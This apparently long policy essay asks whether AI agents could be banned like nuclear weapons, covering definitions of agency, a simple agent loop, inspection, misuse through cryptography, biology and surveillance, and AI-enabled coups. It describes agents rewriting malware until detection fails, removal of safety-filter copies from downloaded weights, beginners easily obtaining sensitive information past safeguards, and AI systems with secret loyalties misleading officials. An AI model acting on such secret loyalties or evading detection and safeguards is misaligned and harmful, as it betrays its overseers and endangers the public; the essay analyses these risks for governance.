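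The causal test gives a clearer answer, though it depends on what the inspector counts as part of the system. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat keeps working as before and makes things worse, so it isn't an agent on its own. Had its designers known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its designers together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems that learn by trial and error. The training process adapts to a changed world, but the finished program usually does not, because its behaviour is fixed by then.

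Under this definition, one chess program could count as an agent and another not, even if they play identical games today. Some programs search through possible moves and their consequences, while others use a trained network that proposes a move at once. Suppose the rules changed so that checkmate lost the game. The searching program would start avoiding checkmate once someone edited its rules, but the network, unless retrained, would keep playing for checkmate and lose. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, avoid this problem by looking only at behaviour. For them, a chess program has agency because it steers reliably towards checkmate whatever its opponent does. That definition is easy to apply, but a ban based on it would cover a chess app on a phone.

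Language models are even harder to classify. Bengio and colleagues hold that a text predictor has no goals, because it models what people write and does not prefer any state of the world. Given the opening of a blackmailer's letter, it continues as a blackmailer, and given a nurse's notes, it continues as a nurse. The intentional stance predicts both continuations well, but the desires belong to the character and last only as long as the text. In their view, tuning on human feedback typically makes a model goal-directed, since it then favours some kinds of answer whatever the prompt. The same network can therefore cross their line after its weights change somewhat.

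The causal test was designed for systems that can learn how their actions work. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because people can tell them that the consequences of their actions have changed. A language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are fixed like the chess network's, but people can tell it about such changes too. If someone writes in the prompt that the "delete" command now makes a copy, a capable model will choose its commands differently. It is unclear whether the model is adapting or predicting what an adaptable person would write, but that question matters more to philosophy than to protecting the files.

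The planner matters most for a tool-only regime, because it is the typical tool. Under Chan and colleagues' definition, a planner has much less agency if a person carries out its plan, because its impact is then indirect. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) draws the same distinction between a chatbot, whose harm often depends on somebody using the malicious code it wrote, and an agent that can hack a website itself. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give much less weight to whether a person carries out the plan. They call an environment "mediated" if a system can affect it only through people, and in their matrix, mediation lowers efficacy by one level. A system with comprehensive influence over what people do scores 4 out of 5, the same as a Waymo robotaxi.

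Bengio and colleagues also accept that people are a kind of affordance, because even a system that only answers questions can affect the world by informing its users' decisions. They warn that asking such a system for action plans could bring back some of the dangers of agents. When a human and a robot pursue the same goal, the causal test in *Discovering Agents* assigns all their decisions to a single agent. The paper treats this as a flaw to repair, but it fairly describes a person who does whatever an AI system tells them to do.

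Only the coding agent comes out as an agent more or less everywhere, so the definitions do agree about a central case. A law could be useful if it covered that case and left courts to argue about thermostats. Most laws have blurred edges. The trouble is that graded profiles do not put even the serious candidates in a single order. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
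|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo robotaxi | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy but lower on every other dimension, so neither is simply more agentic. The robotaxi scores at least as high as the tool-using language model on every dimension except generality. A ban on systems with an autonomy score of 4 or more would cover the robotaxi but not that language model. To get the opposite result, drafters would have to give generality more weight, and their reason would be a prior belief that general systems are more dangerous, not evidence from the scores that they are more agentic.

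### Ten lines of software

On Karnofsky's definitions, only the last step separates a tool from an agent, and ordinary software can supply it. Such software, known as scaffolding, feeds a model observations, carries out its outputs as actions and repeats. A simple version for fixing a computer program looks like this:

```
goal = "Make all the tests pass."
history = ""

repeat at most 50 times:
    question = goal + history + "What command should come next?"
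    answer = model(question)
    if answer is "finished": stop
    result = run(answer)
    history = history + answer + result
```

The model only answers questions here. In the first round it has only the goal, and a sensible answer is the command that runs the tests. The scaffold runs that command and gets back an error message, for example that a date appeared as 01/05/2026 where the test expected 2026-05-01. It adds the command and the error to the history and asks the model again. The model now suggests opening the file that formats dates. In the third round it has the contents of that file and suggests a correction, which the scaffold makes. The scaffold runs the tests again, and if they pass, the model answers "finished". Nobody chose the steps in advance or approved them.

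All three pillars are present. The intelligence is in the model, and the goal is a sentence that the user typed. The affordances are in `run`, which can do whatever the computer's permissions allow. With a bank password, that would include moving money. Bengio and colleagues add that pursuing a goal requires a persistent state, a memory that keeps track of the goal. The `history` line supplies that memory from outside the model. They design their Scientist AI without a persistent state, so it starts afresh with every query.

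Replacing `run(answer)` with code that displays the answer and waits for a person to type in the result would turn the agent back into a planner. A halfway version displays each command and runs it when the person presses a key. That person is deciding something only if she reads the command, and an inspector can't tell from the code whether she does.

A system that refuses to recommend actions does not escape. Scientist AI takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X. Let X be "A skilled engineer wants the tests to pass and has seen this history. What will she type next?" The scaffold can offer a list of candidate commands and pick the likeliest:

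next command = the Y with the highest P(Y | X)

The model has only made forecasts about an imaginary engineer, and it would forecast a saboteur just as readily. The preference for one command over another comes from outside the model, from the choice of question and the instruction to run the most likely answer.

Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could, perhaps inadvertently, turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal and having outside software carry out the answers. They propose that a second copy of the system estimate the probability that an answer will cause harm and withhold the answer if that probability exceeds a threshold. This is a sensible precaution for a company that runs the system on its own computers, but anyone who has obtained the weights can leave the second copy out. Bengio and colleagues also say that technical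 measures will not be enough and that laws and treaties must help, so governments would still have to police agents even if the system itself were non-agentic.

A tool-only rule would therefore leave little distance between what is legal and what is forbidden. The slow and expensive step in building a bomb is getting the material. The equivalent step for an AI agent is training a capable model, which the rule would leave legal. It would forbid the software around the model, which a competent programmer can write in an afternoon. Many people also have a reason to write that software. Grey and Segerie argue that economic pressure favours systems that take on an outcome, such as raising customer satisfaction, over tools that wait for an instruction to send one email.

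A good agent does take more than ten lines of code. It needs ways to recover from mistakes, condense a long history and avoid repeating itself. But this is ordinary engineering, and it becomes less necessary as models improve.

### What an inspector would find

Suppose two companies download the same model. One uses it to comment on code that its programmers have written. The other gives it access to the company's servers and leaves it running unsupervised in a loop over the weekend. The weights are identical, so an inspector who examined only the weights would have to pass both companies or fail both.

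Nuclear inspectors can measure enrichment in a sample of uranium, but agency is often a property of the deployed AI system and not of the model's weights. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that the profile of one underlying model "may vary hugely" with its environment and the tools developers attach to it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) argues more broadly that many interacting AI systems and people can together have a kind of agency, even though the processes inside each one are much simpler.

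Kenton and colleagues give an example of how an analyst can go wrong by examining only part of a system. One common type of learning system has a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor, which uses those predictions to choose actions. An analyst who treats only the critic as an agent will conclude that the system is not trying to influence the world or its reward, although the system as a whole is trying to influence both. Kenton and colleagues also warn that whether a variable is classified as a decision or a goal depends on which other variables the analyst includes, and that the level of detail may affect whether the analyst finds any agents. Two honest inspectors could therefore describe the same installation differently and disagree about whether it contained an agent.

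Agency is sometimes inside the model. A chess program has a built-in preference for winning, and a language model keeps the preferences it acquires from human feedback in every deployment. Any bad preferences would be present in a chat window as well as in an agent loop, where they could do more damage. So the weights are worth inspecting, but finding no problem in them would not show that nobody was running an agent.

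To establish that, an inspector would have to examine the scaffold, the passwords and permissions it holds, and the record of what it has done. All of these can change within minutes after the inspector leaves. This is much more like inspecting chlorine than inspecting bombs, because the same model is an agent or a tool depending on what its owner does with it. Chlorine is easier to inspect in one respect, because a suspiciously large stock is visible from the road. A company that runs a model for legitimate customers already has all the computing power it needs to run it as an agent, so the amount of computing power would not reveal that use.

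### Policing a matter of degree

Not every loop is dangerous. A weak model stays weak inside one, and often gets worse, because its errors accumulate. If a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each right 90 per cent of the time, it completes the task without a mistake only 12 per cent of the time (0.9^20). At 99 per cent a step, it succeeds 82 per cent of the time. These figures understate success, since a model can use error messages from the loop to correct some of its mistakes, but they show why the same scaffold can be useless with one model and highly effective with another. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues think society might safely operate narrow agents, such as those that drive cars, if the limits on their abilities make the risk of losing control small enough, although several narrow systems could still collude.

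This is a strong reply to the fear that any programmer could build a catastrophe in an afternoon, but it gives less support to a ban on agency. If the danger of a loop depends mainly on the model inside it, regulators would do better to assess how capable the model is, and they would have to do so before anyone wrote the loop. The main difference in danger would then be between weak and strong models, and a tool-only regime permits both.

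A second reply is that agentic training leaves traces. Developers who want a reliable agent train a text predictor on thousands of long tasks with real tools and reward it for finishing them, rather than just running it in a loop. This training changes the weights. An inspector might detect the change by testing the model, or could read the training records, which a large developer would struggle to falsify. *Discovering Agents* gives this some support by arguing that simple agents often derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. If so, the training run is a better place to look for agency than the finished weights. Inspectors could visit the few companies that can afford such training, as they visit enrichment plants.

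These traces help only as far as they separate agents from permitted tools, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. Bengio and colleagues attribute goal-directedness to ordinary chatbot tuning as well, so a chat assistant would show some of the same signs. They also say that an untuned model can serve as an agent if the scaffold puts the goal in each prompt, which would leave no agentic training to find. The argument is also based on how training works and doesn't supply a measured signature like that of enriched uranium. Training records can be valuable evidence against a company that set out to build an agent, but they can't show what a customer did with its model afterwards.

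The best reply is that agency can be a matter of degree and still be regulated. Speed is a matter of degree, and speed limits work. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses one-tonne thresholds. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers (1979)* argues that concepts like belief need not be precise in every imaginable case, because they have meaning only within approximate theories. The same is true of agency, so a regulator need not decide whether a thermostat is an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel based their scale of autonomy on the motor industry's six levels of driving automation, which run from a car that a human drives entirely to one that never needs a driver. They also cite the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems into tiers of risk and sets stricter requirements for the higher tiers.

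These precedents show that a graded rule for agents is possible, and they suggest applying it to deployed systems. A regulator judges the automation of a complete car, with its sensors, software and brakes, rather than trying to infer it from a computer chip. Likewise, a rule for AI could cover what a deployed system may do without approval, which accounts and machines it can reach, how long it runs unattended and who can stop it. These are easier to check than whether something has goals, and a firm that sells agents to hospitals or banks would have good reason to comply.

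But each of these precedents has an advantage that a ban on agency lacks. A speed limit has a single number to measure. The driving levels apply to a finished car, which its owner cannot easily raise from level 2 to level 5. And a car in the wrong category, like stolen dynamite, endangers only the people near it. If an agent could cause a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear explosion, a rule that worked for nearly every registered business would not be enough, because someone with a downloaded model and his own computer could still make an agent just by writing the loop.

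## Whether catastrophic harm needs an agent

The coverage test is whether the worst harm requires the thing that a rule forbids. Nuclear explosives pass, since nobody can fight a nuclear war without them. AI agents would pass if the tools that remained legal could cause nothing worse than the AI equivalent of a reactor accident. That is doubtful for misuse. A plot to kill thousands of people or take over a country needs someone who wants to do it, someone who knows how, and people to carry out the work. A group with the will, money and labour may lack only the knowledge. A system that answers questions or draws up designs can provide that, and the plotters can do the rest themselves.

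This argument is stronger for some harms than for others. Knowledge is nearly all an attacker needs to break a code, but it is a much smaller part of what they need to make a weapon.

### A hazard that consists of text

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newest American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

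Much of internet security depends on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. In the RSA system, a computer multiplies two secret prime numbers and publishes the product. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, and no publicly known method can recover them from the product on today's computers. Someone who found a fast method could write it down in a few pages or a short program. Anyone who had it could then read messages encrypted with RSA and forge signatures without using an AI system.

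Anthropic and OpenAI have not said which systems their findings affect. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces his advice to assume that the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common cryptographic methods.

An earlier and less alarming case shows how easily such a result could spread. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on a cryptography blog, explains that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to verify, because its discoverer can share the code and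 anyone can check that it recovers keys. Someone who stole that code could also use it to recover keys.

"Anyone" may be too strong for the December findings. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. If so, the knowledge would be most useful to governments and others with large data centres. There is also time to replace the vulnerable systems, and both companies intend to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027. But replacement can't protect messages already copied. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, warns in the advisory that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later.

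A defender of the ban could reply that finding these weaknesses may have required an agent, even if exploiting them does not. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that the model completed the HAWK research in about 60 hours, which looks more like an agent's work than a reply to a question. Without agents, the discovery might have come years later, and the delay would have been valuable. But on Karnofsky's definitions, a tool may calculate for any length of time if it ends by displaying its answer, and an attack on a cipher is an answer. A mathematician could also work through the problem with a chatbot, one question at a time.

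Governments and companies responded with measures that had little to do with agency and would have made just as much sense if the models had only answered questions. The companies restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and promised safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the laboratories to pause this line of work, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal it.

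### Poisons and viruses on paper

The best-known chemical example dates from 2022, when Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who used AI to search for new medicines, reported making their model favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It proposed 40,000 in under six hours. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), a Japanese article on AI and biological weapons, still introduces the subject with this figure. The model was a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because it produced a list and people decided what to do with it.

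The list of 40,000 molecules was less dangerous than it sounds. Their toxicity was only predicted, nobody made them, and a chemical structure does not include instructions for manufacturing the substance. States have also had nerve agents for decades, so most would-be poisoners did not fail for lack of designs. Still, the experiment shows that a narrow model with no ability to act can do the design work. A law against AI agents would not have covered that model, though the Chemical Weapons Convention would cover any of the molecules that someone made as a weapon, because it is not limited to a list of named chemicals.

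In 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues used a model trained on DNA to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The model only wrote the DNA sequences, and people did all the laboratory work. They had around 300 of the designs built and tested, and 16 produced working viruses. The researchers chose bacteriophages partly because they do not infect people. The ones they made are also among the smallest and best-understood viruses, so this success does not imply that the same method would work for a dangerous virus.

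The newest general models are still uneven at this kind of work. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the models tested by the UK AI Security Institute performed better on biology questions but still struggled to design plasmids, small rings of DNA, from start to finish. A week before the article appeared, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, had warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons.

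OpenAI's own tests suggest that even forecasting deserves attention. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) is a bioinformatics blogger's review of the company's safety document for its latest models. It describes an exploratory test that uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis. OpenAI wants to learn whether such estimates could help researchers decide what to test.

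Bengio's Scientist AI is supposed to make good forecasts, which could include predicting which experiments are likely to fail. A scientist could skip those experiments and reach a vaccine sooner, and someone developing a weapon could save time in the same way. Making the system non-agentic does not remove this ability, because forecasting is its purpose.

### How much a chatbot helps in the laboratory

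To turn a pathogen design into a weapon, someone must obtain materials, keep cells alive and notice when an experiment is going wrong. Much of this work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and find hard to write down. If lack of that knowledge is the main obstacle, advice alone will not produce a catastrophe, and tools are less dangerous than the argument so far implies.

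Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to have access to the internet and the best chatbots of the time, with some of the chatbots' usual safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants received no instructions for the tasks but could try as often as they liked.

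Only four people with chatbots (5.2 per cent) and five without them (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence. Chatbot users did better at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the other group, though this difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. They also got further through almost every stage of the work. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that a chatbot makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source.

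Only nine people completed the whole sequence, so the trial could not show whether chatbots make completing it somewhat more or less likely. It does make a very large effect from those models unlikely. It also shows how hard the work was for beginners on their own, even with a fully equipped laboratory and no need to work in secret.

The results are quite different for work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. Those with access to several chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores, though this comparison may favour the beginners, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no chatbots.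 The chatbots often scored higher alone than when beginners used them, so the beginners were not making full use of them. Most participants (89.6 per cent) reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

A later analysis of the laboratory trial complicates the conclusion these studies would otherwise suggest, that chatbots can supply knowledge but not skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. They concentrated on one task that began with a planning step on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 chatbot users passed this step but only 12 of them finished the task, so most seemed to have failed at the lab bench.

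But the notebooks showed that many people had ordered the right materials along with wrong ones, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked. The success rate for the practical work was therefore as high as 41 per cent (12 out of 29), rather than 21 per cent (12 out of 56). Nobody can know how the others would have done with a correct plan. But the chatbots had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might well show a larger effect.

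The same group doubts that inexperience offers much protection. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), SecureBio scientists divide tacit knowledge by how long it takes to learn. Basic techniques take days under supervision or weeks alone, while the judgement to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They argue that treating these as one makes the barrier look higher than it is, because the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills. The trial gives some reason for caution, since 144 of 153 people failed to complete the core sequence in eight weeks. But they were working part-time and without a teacher, and a determined group could spend longer.

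Even a large improvement in beginners' skills might not increase the risk of disaster by as much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. Presumably they thought other things would still hold people back, such as lacking materials, fearing being caught or not wanting to cause an outbreak.

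Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help to experts matters more for the gravest risks and will come first. An expert already has the practical skills and needs only the missing idea. Limited evidence from actual use supports this. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes five cases in which the company thought people's requests could support the development of biological weapons. All of them were working scientists, and Anthropic did not assert that they meant any harm. One request, which an AI could fulfill without acting autonomously, was for help writing a grant application for research at a military institute on making a virus more capable.

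The physical obstacles to making a virus are a poor argument for singling out agents. An AI agent trying to make one would face the same laboratory work as a person who has asked a chatbot for advice. Because it has no body, it would have to hire people, deceive them or control automated equipment. While such equipment is rare, the difficulty of laboratory work protects society from both agents and tools. If the equipment becomes common, a person using a tool could also send it a design.

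### Surveillance and seizures of power

A government can cause a catastrophe without an exotic weapon. Suppose that the residents of a city make a million ten-minute phone calls a day and the secret police want to hear all of them. That is about 167,000 hours of calls, so the police would need nearly 21,000 people listening in eight-hour shifts, all of whom they would have to pay, supervise and trust. A program that transcribes speech and another that answers "Are these people planning a protest?" could replace almost all of them. Neither program would need a goal or any means of acting. Officers would read the list of flagged calls each morning and make the arrests.

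People already try to use commercial AI to identify and monitor dissidents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes surveillance systems built for this purpose among the cases the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The small number of cases is weak evidence of how common the practice is, and a state that runs its own model would not appear in a company's report.

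Seizing power is a different problem from watching people, and agency matters more to it. Tom Davidson and colleagues studied the possibility in 2025 for Forethought, a research organisation. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* identifies leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials as the likeliest plotters, and warns that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as developing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer systems. Such AI could make a coup easier in these ways:

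- A leader could have a workforce of AI systems loyal only to him.
- Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that other people trust.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most useful capabilities.

The loyal workforce depends on agents. As *AI-enabled coups* points out, even dictators now need other people to serve as soldiers and civil servants. A general who orders troops to fire on a crowd runs the risk that they will refuse. He still runs that risk if a machine advises him on where to place the troops, but not if machines replace them. A ban on AI agents would therefore protect one of the main checks on tyranny, and it works much better here than against poisons or broken codes.

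Exclusive access to an AI can be dangerous even if the AI only answers questions. If only a president's staff could consult a superhuman strategist, they would have a great advantage over courts, journalists and the opposition. An AI with a secret loyalty can also mislead a ministry just by giving advice, but agency adds to the danger because the AI can act on that loyalty before anybody reads its advice.

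The ban would also have to bind the people most likely to break it. Heads of state and generals would oversee enforcement, and company leaders would control the systems that inspectors needed to see. The NPT has a similar weakness, since it lets five countries keep their arsenals. With coups, however, the danger comes mainly from the exempt or disobedient parties, so a rule that everyone else obeyed would accomplish little.

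### What advocates of tools concede

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre describes four classes of risk that would remain even if a ban on the systems he most fears left only AI tools. First, an obedient tool could replace the team of chemists needed to make a chemical weapon. Second, the mass production of machines that imitate people could make fraud more effective and disrupt public debate. Third, he expects automation to displace a great deal of labour over a period of years and to spread to decisions it should be kept out of, such as those of courts. Fourth, companies could personalise persuasion by designing content to be compulsive for a single viewer. He admits that society's record with social media "does not bode well" for handling this last risk.

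He separately discusses the threat of power concentrated in companies, governments or AI systems themselves. His first remedy is to prevent smarter-than-human AI, because it could replace people and groups of people directly. For the tools that remain, he suggests public ownership, payments to people whose data trains the models, and AI assistants with a legal duty to their users. He does not think releasing models for anyone to download would solve the problem.

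Aguirre concluded in March 2025 that tools are "probably manageable if there is will and coordination to do so", provided they remain about as powerful as the most advanced systems of that time. The models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing in late 2026 are well beyond that level, and their discoveries in cryptography are an example of what a more powerful tool might produce. The systems Aguirre wanted to keep included intelligent, general "oracles" that answer questions without acting, and such an oracle might find the same mathematics.

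His position is still consistent, because he asks for major efforts to manage systems that combine two of his three dangerous features, and for restrictions on what developers release. But his proposal therefore relies on much more than a line between tools and agents.

Bengio and colleagues make a similar concession in their design, which uses a second copy of Scientist AI to withhold dangerous answers. They would not need the second copy if the answers were always harmless. Their abstract still lists misuse by malicious people among the risks of unchecked agency. This reasonably describes the AI industry, where companies are racing to build agents. It is weaker as a claim about cause, because much of the help a malicious person wants is understanding, and Scientist AI would supply more of that than anything before it.

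Their claim that understanding is intrinsically safer than acting is more plausible when they apply it to loss of control. A system without goals of its own has no reason to resist its owners, but that doesn't protect against owners who intend to use it for harm.

### The person as the agent

A defender of the simple argument can try to count all these examples as cases of agency. The poisoner, the spy and the general are agents, and so is each of them together with his tool. The causal test of agency even treats a person and a machine pursuing the same goal as a single agent. On this view, every catastrophe that wasn't an accident has involved agency, and the examples confirm that agency is the source of the danger.

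This is true, but a ban on machine agents would not remove the human ones. A bomb also needs a person to decide to use it, and the treaty works because a person without a bomb cannot destroy a city in an afternoon. If we took away only the machine's ability to act, the secret police would still have their list of callers, the code-breaker his few pages of mathematics, and the expert with a laboratory his design. They would lose an assistant that could have done more of the work.

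A better version of the reply is that a rule keeping a person in every chain of action preserves checks on harm. Aguirre's chemists might refuse to make a weapon, or one of them might go to the police. Courts can punish people, and fear deters some of them. Preserving these checks is worth something even if the rule prevents no particular plot.

But tools already remove some of the people a plot depends on. A plot that used to need a chemist, a biologist, a translator and an engineer may now need only its leader and a few labourers who don't know what they are making. The experts were the people best placed to recognise the plot and raise the alarm. A tool-only rule would still require a human leader, but the leader is usually the person with the worst intentions.

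### What agents add to misuse

Agents make misuse worse even where they are unnecessary, and the clearest evidence comes from computer crime. In most of the computer attacks that Anthropic described in September 2026, AI carried out or coordinated the work, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the AI stole. A political activist using stolen API keys (codes that give software access to an online service), several criminals working for money and a state spy each ran campaigns against many victims. Anthropic judges that such campaigns would have taken many skilled people a year earlier.

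In one case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents monitored whether security software detected their programs and rewrote the programs until it no longer did. In another, criminals took more than 2,100 sets of login credentials from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic selected its cases because they were notable and warns that they are not typical, so they show what agents can add but not how often they do. The cases also involved theft, spying and extortion, which are serious but far from catastrophic.

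A chatbot could have explained each step of these attacks, but a person following its advice gets tired, makes mistakes and can attack only a few companies at a time. If the law had stopped Anthropic from selling agents, these groups would have needed more staff or another supplier. Software that turns a model into an attacking agent is already free to download, so some would have found another supplier, while the others would have done less damage.

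A simple calculation shows how tools and agents contribute to a catastrophe that needs only one success. Suppose that ten groups a year attempt something terrible and that each has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 per cent. The figures in the other rows of the table are also invented. In them, tools double each attempt's chance of success and agents raise the number of attempts to 50.

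| Situation | Attempts a year | Chance of success for each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 1% | 10% |
| Tools only | 10 | 2% | 18% |
| Tools and agents | 50 | 2% | 64% |

With these numbers, a perfectly enforced ban on agents would greatly reduce the yearly risk, from 64 to 18 per cent, but the remaining risk would still be nearly twice what it was before AI. If tools made each attempt ten times as likely to succeed, the yearly risk would be about 65 per cent even under the ban, about the same as in the bottom row of the table.

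The assumption that agents multiply attempts by five suits computer attacks better than biology. An agent can try thousands of passwords overnight, but each attempt to make a virus takes people, equipment and weeks of work. In biology, agents may contribute more by improving the designs. According to *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, agents can now run parts of the specialised design software that used to require training, so more people can use it. Experts can use agents to test and refine far more designs than before. In some early projects, AI chooses the experiments and people carry them out in the laboratory.

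## Whether harmless agents can be told apart and given up

A ban on AI agents would take them away from programmers and bookkeepers as well as from extortionists. The test here is whether people could give up these harmless uses without losing much, as they did with nuclear explosions for digging canals. That depends on how much more an agent can do than a person using a tool, and on whether a regulator could recognise the harmless agents and exempt them, which would make the loss much smaller.

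### What people use agents for

A language model needs extra software to do anything outside a chat window. Since November 2024, developers have published much of this software in a common format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which a model can use a calendar, a database or a web browser. Developers call each function in this software a "tool", although these functions turn what Karnofsky calls a tool into an agent.

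For *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 of these functions from public repositories, covering the 16 months to February 2026. A language model sorted them by what they let an agent do. Perception functions read data, reasoning functions analyse it, and action functions change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 labels and agreed with 81 per cent of them.

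About half of the published functions only read data, and 36 per cent act. But the share of downloads going to functions that act rose from 27 per cent at the start of the period to 65 per cent at the end, mainly because of general-purpose functions that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Software work accounts for 90 per cent of downloads. Stein also estimated the stakes, using an American survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's money or reputation. Most functions that act support occupations that score in the middle on that survey, though functions for financial transactions are growing fast.

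These figures show the direction of change better than its size. Stein had download counts for only a fifth of the MCP servers, the small programs that package the functions. Agents may never have used some of the functions that people downloaded, and developers trying things out probably add more to the count than offices with a settled routine. Still, the growth is in the part of AI that a tool-only regime would forbid.

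Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much an agent can finish by itself. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects that clients had paid for, Claude Fable 5.2's work was at least as good as a human professional's in 41.3 per cent of projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 per cent. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Clients still have to check the results, because more than half fall short, but an agent that does two projects in five to a professional standard is valuable.

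Computer security offers the most striking example of agents' usefulness. Programmers usually look for bugs by testing, which cannot show that none remain. Formal verification can rule bugs out by proving mathematically that a program has some property, but it used to be so laborious that experts spent 20 person-years on the core of a single operating system. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are code that many other programs reuse.

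*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), on the Russian technology site OpenNET, describes the method. The researchers started from existing tests that feed a library generated data. They turned each test into a claim that no input up to 64 megabytes could crash the program, which Claude then had to prove. The proofs run to about 180 million lines. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

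### What it would cost to put a person back

This value counts against a tool-only regime only if tools would fail to deliver it. Aguirre expects tools and human experts together to provide most of what people want from AI, and the 180 million lines of proof partly support him. A checking program can confirm each proof mechanically, so nobody has to approve the lines by hand, which would take one person 25 years at one line a second, eight hours a day and 250 days a year. And a proof, like an attack on a cipher, is an answer that a tool could display. If the law treated a system that can only write proofs and submit them to a checker as a tool, this work could continue under the ban, with a person needed only to install the repairs.

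Ordinary office work is a harder case. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to finish a job that would take a skilled person a day. If the law required a person to approve every step, at 15 seconds each, the approvals would take 50 minutes. A firm that ran 1,000 such jobs a day would need about 100 people to approve the steps, while the agents did the work of 1,000. On these invented figures, the rule would use up about a tenth of the labour the agents save.

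Many firms already accept a similar restriction. Stein cites a survey of people who deploy agents, in which 68 per cent limited them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. A rule requiring approvals would change little for these firms.

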